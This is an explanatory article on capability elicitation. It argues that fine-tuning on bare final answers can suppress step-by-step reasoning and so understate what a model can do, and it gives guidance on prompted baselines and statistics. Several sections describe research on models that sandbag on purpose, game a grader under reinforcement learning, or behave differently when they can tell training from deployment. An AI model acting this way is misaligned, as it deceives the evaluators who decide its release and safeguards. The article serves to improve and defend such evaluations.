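# Fine-tuning on final answers and the loss of step-by-step reasoning in capability tests

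## Why capability tests use fine-tuning as well as prompting

A capability test measures what an AI system can do rather than what it usually does. Evaluators give a language model tasks with checkable results, such as answering science questions, solving programming problems, or breaking into a deliberately insecure computer, and count how many it completes. Developers and governments use the scores to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. A score that understates a model's ability is dangerous because the developer may release the model with inadequate safeguards.

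Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis of what such tests assume, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces a number the model will not exceed, on some measure of risk, once it is in use. An ordinary test score shows only that the model can do at least this well, not how much better it might have done with other instructions. Elicitation is the effort to close that gap by prompting, training or equipping a model so that a test shows the best it can do. Under-elicitation occurs when the result still falls below what the model can do because of how someone prompted or trained it.

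*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a model as having a capability if it performs the task well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. Telling a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Under this definition, a failed test proves little, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

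Evaluators therefore also fine-tune the model, training it further on the kind of task they want to test. Most expect the fine-tuned score to be at least as high as the prompted one, and it usually is. But it can be lower when the training examples contain only final answers and the model needs to reason step by step to reach them. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to skip that reasoning, and the test understates what the model could do before fine-tuning.

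### Prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Prompting changes only the text the model receives and leaves its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, unchanged. An evaluator can reword the instructions, tell the model to take its time, or put a few solved examples ahead of the question (few-shot prompting). Prompting takes little compute and is easy to undo, but it depends on the evaluator finding the right words.

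Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights. The evaluator collects demonstrations, each pairing a task with a response to imitate, and training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) of that response. The model learns not only the correct result but also the response's length, layout, and whether it shows any working.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model isn't given a response to copy, it can solve the task in its own way. However, RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, because an approach that never appears among the attempts is never rewarded.

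### Reasoning traces

A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written becomes part of the input for the next token, so it can use its own text as scratch paper. If a model is asked for 23 × 47 and must give only the answer, it has to start writing the digits immediately. If it can first write that 23 × 40 is 920 and 23 × 7 is 161, it then only has to add them to get 1,081. A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes to work out a problem before giving its answer.

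Some models write a trace when prompted to, but may otherwise answer straight away. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes either an instruction to think step by step or solved examples that show their working. Reasoning models write a trace by default because their developers trained them to, largely with RL. They put the trace in a reasoning block, between special markers before the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3 are reasoning models that anyone can download and fine-tune.

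For an evaluator, the difference mostly affects where to look for what makes a model reason step by step. If a model reasons on request, the evaluator can see the cue in the prompt. A reasoning model's habit of reasoning is in its weights, so fine-tuning can change it even when the prompt stays the same. Fine-tuning can also train a model to ignore a cue that is still in the prompt.

### Why fine-tuning should find at least as much

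A model may have a skill that some habit masks. It may refuse the task, imitate a mediocre writer, or underperform on purpose, which the literature calls sandbagging. An evaluator who relies on prompts has to find wording that stops the habit. Fine-tuning avoids this search because each demonstration that differs from what the habit would produce pushes the weights away from the habit. A few demonstrations should be enough. Redwood Research points out that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, much like "do not refuse", and that a handful of examples is enough to train refusals away.

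An evaluator can fine-tune a model while keeping the best prompt in place. Without any training, the score would equal the prompted score, so training should only raise it.

Hidden capabilities are hard to study in ordinary models, because an evaluator who fails to find a capability does not know whether it is there. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by using password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a particular password and about as badly as a much weaker model when it does not. The score with the password shows how much performance there is to recover. They then fine-tuned the models without using the password and measured how much performance returned. They tested models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks.

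| Hidden capability | Demonstrations | What SFT recovered without the password |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | GPT-4's solutions | Nearly all; 4 examples did almost as well as 512 |
| Solving competition mathematics (the MATH dataset) | GPT-4's solutions | Nearly all; again 4 examples did almost as well as 512 |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | Reference critiques | A quick gain from few examples, then a level well short of the password score |
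| Answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning (the MMLU dataset) | The correct option | Nearly all, but only after a few hundred examples |

On tasks with long responses, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and a model with hidden ability in both coding and mathematics recovered both after training on either one.

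Fine-tuning restored performance more slowly on MMLU than on the other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full written solution and is easier to memorise. MMLU was the only one of the four tasks that used answer-only data, meaning demonstrations that give the final answer without working. These eventually succeeded, but the capability they restored was answering without reasoning, so the model had no working to lose. In mathematics, where the model did need its steps, the demonstrations were written solutions. None of the four tasks tested answer-only data on a skill that depends on working, which is where the problem could arise.

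SFT fell short when the demonstrations were worse than the model's hidden skill. Training on reference critiques of code never brought the model up to the password level, because RL had made its hidden skill better than those references. Training on samples from the strong model itself closed the gap. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, lifted the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but not to the ceiling, however many examples they saw. Anthropic had assessed some dangerous capabilities of Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that results obtained this way support a weaker claim than they seem to.

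RL had a different weakness, which was that it relied on the model sometimes producing correct solutions. In one variant, the model wrote 640 solutions per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the coding and critique performance. In mathematics, however, the locked model started at the level of Pythia-1B, a very small model, and produced so few correct solutions that there was little to reinforce.

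These conditions make the skill easier to recover, because a password-locked model has already been trained on the good behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues say their results are less informative about accidental under-elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. In a toy setting, small models that had been locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

Still, on balance, this evidence favours fine-tuning. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues found in *The Elicitation Game* that prompting could recover hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could do so on a code-generation task. They recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

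*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cut the number of demonstrations to one and used a larger model, with 70 billion parameters. The study used two models that underperformed on some tests unless a password was present. The researchers trained each model for many passes on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test, then kept the version that gained most. Both models recovered their full performance. One always scored higher than it had with the password. The other, which held back only on a set of hacking exercises, gained about 35 percentage points on them, whereas the password raised its score by only 13.

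An overshoot that large suggests that the transcript did more than stop models from underperforming. Models that had not been underperforming also improved, in two cases by 10 points on a reasoning or science test. On tic-tac-toe, nearly every model rose towards 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way, so the model could replay the winning moves from the transcript. Picking the best version by its test score also inflates the result somewhat.

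Training worked when it used the same kind of task as the test. When Taylor and colleagues instead trained the models to comply with harmful requests, which had nothing to do with the tests, refusals dropped almost to zero and scores on most tests fell. Earlier experimenters had got better results from this sort of training, though often with data much closer to the tests. Training on one test and measuring on another gave mixed results. Training on a transcript of a science question added 17 points on the hacking exercises for the model that underperformed broadly, but training on other tests did not improve the hacking score of the model that underperformed only on hacking. Changing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* also acknowledges that nobody may be able to write a perfect demonstration for messy,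 open-ended tasks, and that outside testers often have no access to training at all.

### The training signal has to penalise underperformance

Redwood Research breaks the case for fine-tuning into three claims. First, a model that underperforms on the test must also underperform on the training tasks, because otherwise training has nothing to correct. Second, underperforming during training must lead to a higher loss (the measure of error that SFT reduces) or a lower reward. Third, when it does, training must remove the underperformance.

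Training on bare final answers threatens the assumption that fine-tuning does not lower a model's performance. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that assumption fails whenever the demonstrator cannot show a method as good as the model's own. This can happen even when the model is not superhuman because, as Redwood Research points out, a model's best strategy may simply differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model trained to imitate the experts would lose a habit that suits it. In *Stress testing capability elicitation by training*, Roger and Greenblatt argue that many good demonstrations force a model to do well if they closely match how the model itself would best do the task, but that such demonstrations can be very hard to make.

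*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tests the condition experimentally. When the supervisor was only moderately weaker than the model, SFT on the supervisor's demonstrations recovered nearly all of the model's capability. When the supervisor was much weaker, SFT recovered less, and a round of RL was needed afterwards to close the gap. RL alone almost always taught the model to game the grader. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that, with the weakest supervisor, SFT followed by RL recovered 88% of the true capability in mathematics and 99% in science. These figures fell to 36% and 60% when the model could tell training from deployment.

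In all of these cases, the demonstrations were poor because the demonstrator was weaker than the model or worked differently. A bare correct answer is an odder kind of bad demonstration because its result is right. SFT trains the model to match the target text, not just to reach the same result. If the model does best by writing ten lines of working before it answers, but the target starts with the answer, then starting with working raises the loss. Training reduces the loss by making the model start with the answer, even though its original method was better.

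Suppose a model gets 90% of tasks right when it reasons step by step and 50% when it answers immediately. If it reasons through a share q of the tasks, its overall accuracy is 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q). With a good prompt, q might be 0.95, for a score of 88%. If fine-tuning on final answers alone lowers q to 0.05, the score falls to 52%, even though the model is as accurate as before with either method. The training may well raise the accuracy of immediate answers a little, but it would have to raise it from 50% to about 88% to make up the loss.

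The simpler version of the argument also fails here. Zero training leaves the prompted score unchanged, but the next step of SFT moves the model towards the target text, which raises the score only if imitating that text is a good way to do the task. Even demonstrations that include step-by-step reasoning carry some of this risk. Taylor and colleagues warn that reasoning models often develop a distinctive style of reasoning, which fine-tuning on another model's transcripts could disrupt.

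Models sometimes score higher when prompted than after fine-tuning. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested two password-locked Mistral models. With five solved examples in the prompt, the models scored 57.8% and 51.4%. After SFT of all the weights on correct demonstrations, they averaged 28.2% and 17.8%. Training only a small set of added weights gave 39.2% and 21.5%. Results varied considerably between runs, and Niyigaba and colleagues do not attribute the shortfall to lost reasoning, so unstable training may fully explain it. Even so, an evaluator who reported only the first model's fine-tuned average would have understated its capability by 19 to 30 points.

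## How training on bare answers stops a model from working step by step

The loss that SFT reduces depends only on the tokens of the target response. For a task x and a target with tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the loss on one demonstration is

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to a token after everything that precedes it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats, a token with probability 0.05 adds 3.0. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the demonstrations.

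In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write each target as a trace followed by an answer, a. Answer-only data leaves out the trace, so the loss reduces to −log p(a | x), where x is the question. This loss is higher when the model is less likely to write the answer straight after the question. Any probability the model gives to starting with working is unavailable for starting with the answer, so it raises the loss.

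### A worked example

The probability that a model gives a bare correct answer is the probability that it answers immediately times the probability that an immediate answer is correct. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so it is the sum of one term for the format and one for the answer.

With a good prompt, the invented model from earlier reasons through 95% of tasks and gets 90% of those right. If only 30% of its immediate answers are correct, it scores 87% overall. Assuming for simplicity that these probabilities are the same for every question, the immediate-answer format adds −ln 0.05 = 3.0 nats to the loss on answer-only data, and the answer adds −ln 0.30 = 1.2 nats.

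Learning the format therefore reduces the training loss more than learning the answers does, and it is also easier. Every demonstration teaches the same format, whatever the question, so a few updates can change the format the model uses. The correct answers differ from question to question, and the model would need a new skill to give them immediately on tasks it hasn't seen. Suppose training ends with the model answering immediately 98% of the time, and its immediate answers improve a little, from 30% to 35% correct.

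| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks answered immediately | 5% | 98% |
| Accuracy of immediate answers | 30% | 35% |
| Accuracy after reasoning | 90% | 90% |
| Loss from the format | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| Loss from the answer | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Total loss | 4.20 | 1.07 |
| Test score | 87% | 36% |

The loss has fallen by about three-quarters, nearly all of it because of the change of format, while the score has fallen by more than half. The loss on held-out examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because those examples are also bare answers and their loss falls in the same way. Only a test that lets the model write freely and grades the result would reveal it.

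The loss doesn't measure how accurately the model reasons step by step. During training the model never sees its own reasoning followed by a right or wrong answer, so training doesn't directly improve or weaken that skill. The skill could still change as a side effect, because the same weights produce both bare answers and step-by-step responses.

Fine-tuning matches the prompted score only if the model's immediate answers become about as accurate as that whole score. Let s be the share of answers given immediately, d their accuracy, and w the accuracy of answers with working. The score is then w − s(w − d). If w stays the same, fine-tuning matches the prompted score only when s(w − d) does not grow. In the example, fine-tuning raises this product from 0.05 × 60 = 3 percentage points to 0.98 × 55 ≈ 54. The condition is easy to meet when working adds two points to accuracy, but very hard when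 it adds sixty.

### Why immediate answers often cannot catch up

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on written solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. A model of the same size solved 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to output the final answer directly.

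Part of that difference may come from a calculator. Cobbe and colleagues put annotations in the written solutions, and at test time a calculator filled in the result whenever the model wrote one. A model that writes no steps cannot use the calculator. The comparison is also between two fine-tuned models, so it shows how much the form of the target matters but not whether either model fell below its own prompted score. According to Yu and colleagues, several later studies also found that models fine-tuned without written reasoning did much worse or generalised poorly.

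For some tasks, more training on bare answers can't solve the problem, because a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can only do a limited number of operations in sequence before the next token. It passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can only use what the layers below it have produced, so the number of layers sets the limit. The model can do many operations in parallel within a layer, and a longer question gives it more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. Writing a token gets around the limit because the token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, where the model can build on it.

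For example, a model might have to give the final order of five cups after many rearrangements, each applied to the order left by the one before. Every step is trivial if the model can write down the order after each rearrangement, but if it must answer immediately, it has to combine all the rearrangements within its fixed number of layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on the mathematical version of this task, composing permutations of five elements. The models could solve it when they wrote out the steps, but otherwise their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, about what guessing would give. The step-by-step models also received more information in training, since their targets included the intermediate results. To check whether this explained the difference, Li and colleagues trained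 other models to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in as input. These models couldn't build on their own output, and they did worse than the models that wrote their steps, especially when they had few layers.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came close to testing answer-only data directly in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They made a million training examples for each of four tasks, including evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, then made a second version of each dataset without the intermediate steps. Three-layer transformers trained on the full solutions were almost perfect at every difficulty level. Models trained only on the answers mostly scored below 60%, even with up to five layers, and did worse on longer problems. These models were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier step-by-step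 reasoning to lose. The results show that even many correct answers may not teach a model to do without the steps.

The theory behind these results compares a transformer that answers immediately with a circuit of fixed depth. Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly solve arithmetic expressions or linear equations of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If the model can write out the derivation, a constant size is enough, with five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations. The impossibility proof assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe. The conjecture is roughly that circuits of fixed depth (TC⁰) cannot do everything that circuits of slowly growing depth (NC¹) can. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known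 results for transformers without written steps place them within TC⁰.

How much a model writes also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out what a transformer can compute when the number of written steps grows at different rates with the length n of the input:

- With steps in proportion to log n, it gains little, and they know of no concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help.
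- With steps in proportion to n, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a limited memory. Tracking the cups is a task of this kind.
- With steps that grow as a polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The positive results assume slightly idealised attention and normalisation, and they show that suitable weights exist without showing that training will find them. They still suggest that adding one sentence of explanation to each demonstration may not be enough, because if a task needs more intermediate steps as the problem grows, a fixed-length target leaves out most of them.

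These theorems establish which problems some transformer could solve, but an evaluator wants to know about an existing model that someone is about to fine-tune. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) address that case in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it, and prove that a model's accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling once its trace is erased or replaced with text that doesn't depend on the trace. The proof holds for every transformer, however it was trained. If a task's ceiling is 40%, fine-tuning on bare answers cannot produce a model that answers immediately and scores 80%.

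On cup-like problems, where the limit on what a model can do without a trace is known, small transformers trained without one stayed accurate only on sequences short enough for their number of layers. With more layers, they stayed accurate on longer sequences before accuracy collapsed. Nobody knows this limit for ordinary benchmarks, so He and colleagues measured what happened when they erased the traces of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped by between 52 and 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics, MATH-500 and AIME. Shuffling the sentences of the trace did no harm, because the model could still read the answer, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing it.

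Those drops are probably larger than the loss fine-tuning would cause, because nobody had trained these models to answer without a trace, and such training might recover part of the difference. The theorems also concern problems that grow without limit, while test questions have a limited size, and a model with a hundred layers may be deep enough for many of them. The theory therefore can't predict the score on a particular test, but it does explain why immediate answers should fall furthest behind on the longest problems, which are often the ones that matter most in a capability test.

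### Learning to do the steps internally

A model can sometimes learn to do without written steps if training removes them gradually. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) first trained models on full solutions, then removed the working a few tokens at a time as training continued, until only the answer was left. With this method, GPT-2 Small multiplied two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while ordinary training on bare answers failed beyond four-digit numbers. The larger Mistral 7B solved more than half of the GSM8K problems without writing any steps.

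This is consistent with the limits on serial computation, since nine-digit multiplication has a fixed size. It shows that ordinary answer-only training can leave a model far short of what its layers can do. At each stage of staged training, the model only has to do internally a small piece of the working it previously wrote out, whereas abrupt training on answers requires it to find the whole hidden procedure at once. But staged training needs written solutions, and an evaluator who has them can usually get a better measurement by leaving them in the demonstrations.

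Training a model to imitate one that already reasons internally doesn't seem to teach it to do the same. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can get more arithmetic problems right if it first writes meaningless filler, such as counting from 1 to 100, which gives it more tokens over which to compute. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-235B on this filler and the answers that followed. Qwen3 learned to write the filler and its arithmetic improved, but it did just as well without the filler. The useful computation happened inside Opus 4.5's network, so Qwen3 couldn't learn it from the text. The improvement without filler does show that SFT can raise the accuracy of immediate answers even in a very large model.

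### Tasks where bare answers are enough

Some tasks don't need step-by-step reasoning. If a question asks for the boiling point of ethanol, the model either recalls the fact or doesn't, and writing a paragraph first adds little. Answer-only data suits such questions, and it was enough for the multiple-choice tests that Greenblatt and colleagues ran without reasoning. But recall can also require several steps in order. To name the capital of the country where a certain chemist was born, a model must first identify the country, and a longer chain of such links is more like the cups example.

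Some calculations also need little depth. For example, a network can add a list of numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 7 by combining the numbers in parallel, even though the task looks sequential. Li and colleagues found that shallow transformers did this well without written steps on lists of moderate length, although written steps still helped on long ones. The number of steps in a person's solution is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model needs to write out steps.

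Classification matters more to evaluators, because many tests ask for a label or a decision. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given moment in a group conversation. They scored the model by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the two decisions equal weight even though only about 13% of moments call for speaking. They then fine-tuned it on the decision alone.

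| Model | Trained on bare decisions? | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.620 | 0.367 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 0.104 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 0.713 | 0.562 |

Before training, the smaller model relied heavily on its reasoning trace, and without one it chose to speak at almost every moment. After training on bare decisions, both it and the larger model beat their previous best scores with reasoning when they answered immediately, which put both past the break-even point. This is probably because the task depends on knowing how readily to speak, which a model can learn from thousands of labelled examples but can't easily work out from the conversation. Prompting GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to reason did not reliably help.

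If an evaluator had used only the untrained model without a trace as the baseline, the score would have risen from 0.096 to 0.620. The best prompted method already scored 0.536, so the real gain was 0.084. If the fine-tuned model had scored 0.45, the first comparison would still have shown a large gain, but the test would have understated what the model could do, since prompting alone got a higher score.

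### Why the habit spreads beyond the training task

Evaluators often train on one set of tasks and test on another. A model trained to give bare answers to chemistry questions may then stop working through algebra problems, even though the training data contained none. The loss on the chemistry data doesn't require this, since a model could in principle answer chemistry questions immediately and still work through algebra problems step by step. There are three main accounts of why the habit spreads.

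Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Preserving In-Context Learning Ability in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, attribute the loss to format specialisation. Fine-tuning on a single task teaches the model that task's output format, which it then uses on other tasks. They found that this happens at the very beginning of fine-tuning, as the worked example suggests. Their method, ProMoT, first freezes the model's weights and trains only a soft prompt, a short string of adjustable numbers placed before the input, which picks up much of the format. It then trains the weights with the soft prompt in place, and removes the soft prompt for other tasks. Models trained this way kept more of their ability to learn other tasks from examples in the prompt. On this account, the damage should come early, even from a small amount of data, and should shrink if a removable component holds the format during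 training.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) argue that fine-tuning changes how a model identifies its task. A prompt rarely specifies exactly what kind of response it calls for, so the model in effect has to infer the task, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the tasks in the training data. On this account, a model trained to give bare answers to chemistry questions would also skip the working on an algebra question that looks similar. If this is right, the loss should be worst on prompts that resemble the training data, and making a prompt look less like that data should bring the old behaviour back. They tested this by translating prompts into languages that were less common in the fine-tuning data. This recovered some abilities that had seemed lost, including reasoning ability that had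 declined after fine-tuning on code.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside small models whose abilities they had designed. They found that fine-tuning usually left the underlying ability in place and added a thin transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. A little further training on a related task restored the ability far faster than the model could have learned it from scratch, as expected if a wrapper is easy to remove.

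The three accounts overlap and could all be true of the same model. For example, a wrapper could be a preference for short outputs that the model applies whenever it treats a prompt as one of its training tasks. Each account suggests a different approach for an evaluator to try: keeping the format out of the weights, rewording the test prompts, or briefly retraining the model.

Later evidence supports the idea that fine-tuning can switch reasoning on or off without creating or destroying it. In one study described in a survey by Yu and colleagues, as few as ten reasoning examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning performance. Ten faulty examples can hardly have taught the model the subject, so they more likely taught it to use an ability it already had. The quick recovery of the password-locked models also fits this idea, though their developers had hidden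 those abilities on purpose. Other studies in the same survey suggest that fine-tuning can do more than add a thin wrapper. Some found that SFT on written reasoning increased the set of problems a model could solve at all, and one argued that SFT may damage reasoning while adding knowledge.

Mendi and Bent provide a more direct test, because they trained a model that had a reasoning mode on bare decisions. If training had only taught the model to answer immediately and left its ability intact, turning the reasoning mode back on should have returned the 8B model's score to about 0.536, but it scored 0.367. Prompting it to reason, or starting its response with the opening of a reasoning trace, lowered performance further. These results count against the simplest version of the wrapper account and against the worked example's assumption that reasoning stays as accurate as before. They are weaker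 evidence about mistaken task inference, because the test prompts came from the training task, where that account predicts the strongest effect.

The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned worse. With its reasoning mode on, the fine-tuned model wrongly spoke at 62% of the moments that called for silence, up from 23%, but it missed only 24% of the moments that called for speaking, down from 58%. Training had made it much readier to speak, which can lower macro-F1 even if the reasoning is no worse. Some responses may also have lacked a proper trace. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) accounts for this possibility by counting missing traces separately from bad ones. The larger model, by contrast, scored higher in reasoning mode after training on bare decisions, rising from 0.494 to 0.562 on a 200-item test. Answer-only training had apparently taught it something about the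 task that it could also use when it reasoned, although it still did better when it answered immediately.

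## Measuring the prompted model first, and cases where fine-tuning fell below it

An evaluator can only tell that fine-tuning has lowered a model's score by comparing it with a good score from before fine-tuning. With a poor baseline, the gain that Mendi and Bent got from training on bare decisions would have looked far larger than it was. The evaluator therefore starts by measuring the prompted score, which is the model's score before fine-tuning with the best prompt found on separate development tasks. Measuring it before any training is better because an evaluator who has already seen a high fine-tuned score has less reason to keep improving the prompt.

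### Building the prompted baseline

The simplest improvement to a prompt is an instruction to reason. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) introduced a method that needs no solved examples but prompts the model twice. The first prompt adds "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model writes out its working. The second gives the model the question and that working, and asks for the final answer in the right format, such as a number or a letter. The working can take any form because only the final answer has to follow a format.

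Solved examples that show their working can raise accuracy further. *Evaluating Prompting Strategies for Chart Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) tested four prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The question alone gave an average accuracy of 69.8%. An instruction to reason raised this to 72.2%, examples without working to 72.3%, and examples with working to 77.0%. An evaluator who used only the question would have set the baseline about seven points too low. The best prompt also made the responses 2.5 to 3 times as long.

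More elaborate prompts aren't always better, though. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), specialised prompting methods for logic problems sometimes did worse than just asking the question. Worked examples may also do nothing for strong recent models except show the answer format. An evaluator has to try several prompts, including one that asks for an immediate answer, because reasoning lowers the score on some tasks.

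Reasoning also makes responses longer, and test software usually cuts off a response after a set number of tokens. If the cut comes before the final answer, the grader marks the response wrong, however good the reasoning was. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared pairs of models of the same family and size, only one of which had extra training on long reasoning. The reasoning version of Microsoft's Phi-4 used 16 times as many tokens as the plain version, and the reasoning version of the smaller Phi-4-mini used about 11 times as many. A limit that one model rarely reaches can therefore cut off most of another's responses. The evaluator should count how many responses reach the limit and raise it until very few do.

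In *GRADE* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored 0.72 with its reasoning mode off and 0.22 with it on. The score was lower with reasoning on because the reasoning trace was empty, not because the model reached the 1,024-token limit.

The grading program also has to find the answer in the response. For *Chain-of-Questions Training with Latent Answers for Robust Multistep Question Answering* (2023), the researchers told GPT-3.5 to introduce its answer with "The answer is", but it sometimes wrote "Final answer is" or "Answer:", so their program had to look for every variant. Their prompt also asked for a short answer that did not repeat the question. Removing those two sentences lowered the scores on two reading tests by more than 10%. Removing the instruction to reason lowered them less, by about 8% on one test and 2% on the other.

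Poor answer extraction lowers the prompted model's score more than the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning teaches the exact answer format, so the grader can parse nearly every response. The prompted model may lose marks for correct answers in an unexpected format. Reading a few dozen of the responses marked wrong is usually enough to catch this.

Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging several attempts per task gives a steadier score. The evaluator can also score the most common answer across attempts, a method called self-consistency. This often raises the score of a model that reasons, because mistakes tend to differ from one reasoning trace to the next. The prompted and fine-tuned models need the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule. An evaluator who compared a vote over sixteen prompted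 attempts with a single fine-tuned attempt would learn little about the effect of training.

Finally, evaluators must choose the prompt on separate tasks from those used for the reported score. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty equally good prompts and chance moves each score by about 3 points. The highest of the twenty scores will typically be 5 or 6 points too high. Choosing the prompt on development tasks and then running it once on the test tasks avoids this bias. The same applies to choosing among saved versions of a fine-tuned model.

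The development tasks should also resemble the test tasks. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained Google's 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 on problems from GSM8K. The saved version they picked for doing best on GSM8K scored 23.8% there and 33.2% on three other sets of word problems. The version they picked for doing best on the other three sets scored 21.2% on GSM8K and 35.0% on those sets.

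### How a weak baseline hides the loss

Suppose a model solves 140 of 200 test tasks when it has a good prompt and enough tokens to finish. After fine-tuning on final answers alone, it solves 116. The table, again with invented numbers, shows what an evaluator would conclude from each of three baselines.

| How the evaluator measured the baseline | Solved before | Solved after | Apparent effect of fine-tuning |
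|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason, with room to finish | 140 (70%) | 116 (58%) | 12 points lower |
| Prompt to answer immediately | 90 (45%) | 116 (58%) | 13 points higher |
| Prompt to reason, but the limit cuts off 60 of the correct responses | 80 (40%) | 116 (58%) | 18 points higher |

The fine-tuned model is the same in every row. Neither mistake affects its score, because it answers immediately regardless of the prompt, and its short responses fit within any limit. Both mistakes lower the baseline score, so they make fine-tuning look better than it is.

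How much a weak prompt understates a model's ability depends on the task. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, an instruction to give only the answer lowered reasoning models' scores on basic mathematics by just 1.4 to 3.9 points. But it shortened their responses by only 38% to 63%, so they may still have worked through some steps. On competition mathematics, He and colleagues found far larger drops when they erased the reasoning traces entirely.

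Published results often use the weaker baseline. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on reasoning written in ordinary language raised a Llama model's score on a set of deduction problems from 31.7% to 67.5%, and a Qwen model's from 46.6% to 71.0%. Both starting scores come from asking the question directly, although the study found that instructions to reason and solved examples generally helped. A better prompt might not have closed gaps this large, especially since the models often worked through the logic without being told to, but the gain over the best prompt was probably smaller.

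### Comparing the two models on the same tasks

The evaluator should run both models on the same test tasks and record which of them solved each one. In the example above, suppose both models solve 100 tasks, neither solves 44, the prompted model alone solves 40, and the fine-tuned model alone solves 16. The 144 tasks on which the models agree don't help show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 56.

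If fine-tuning had made no difference overall, those 56 tasks should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b tasks solved only by the first model and c solved only by the second, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 16)² / (40 + 16) = 576 / 56 ≈ 10.3

By chance alone, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and 10.3 about once in 750 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 5 to 19 percentage points. If the evaluator had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, a gap this large would have occurred by chance about once in 80 times. Pairing the results gives a clearer answer because it removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

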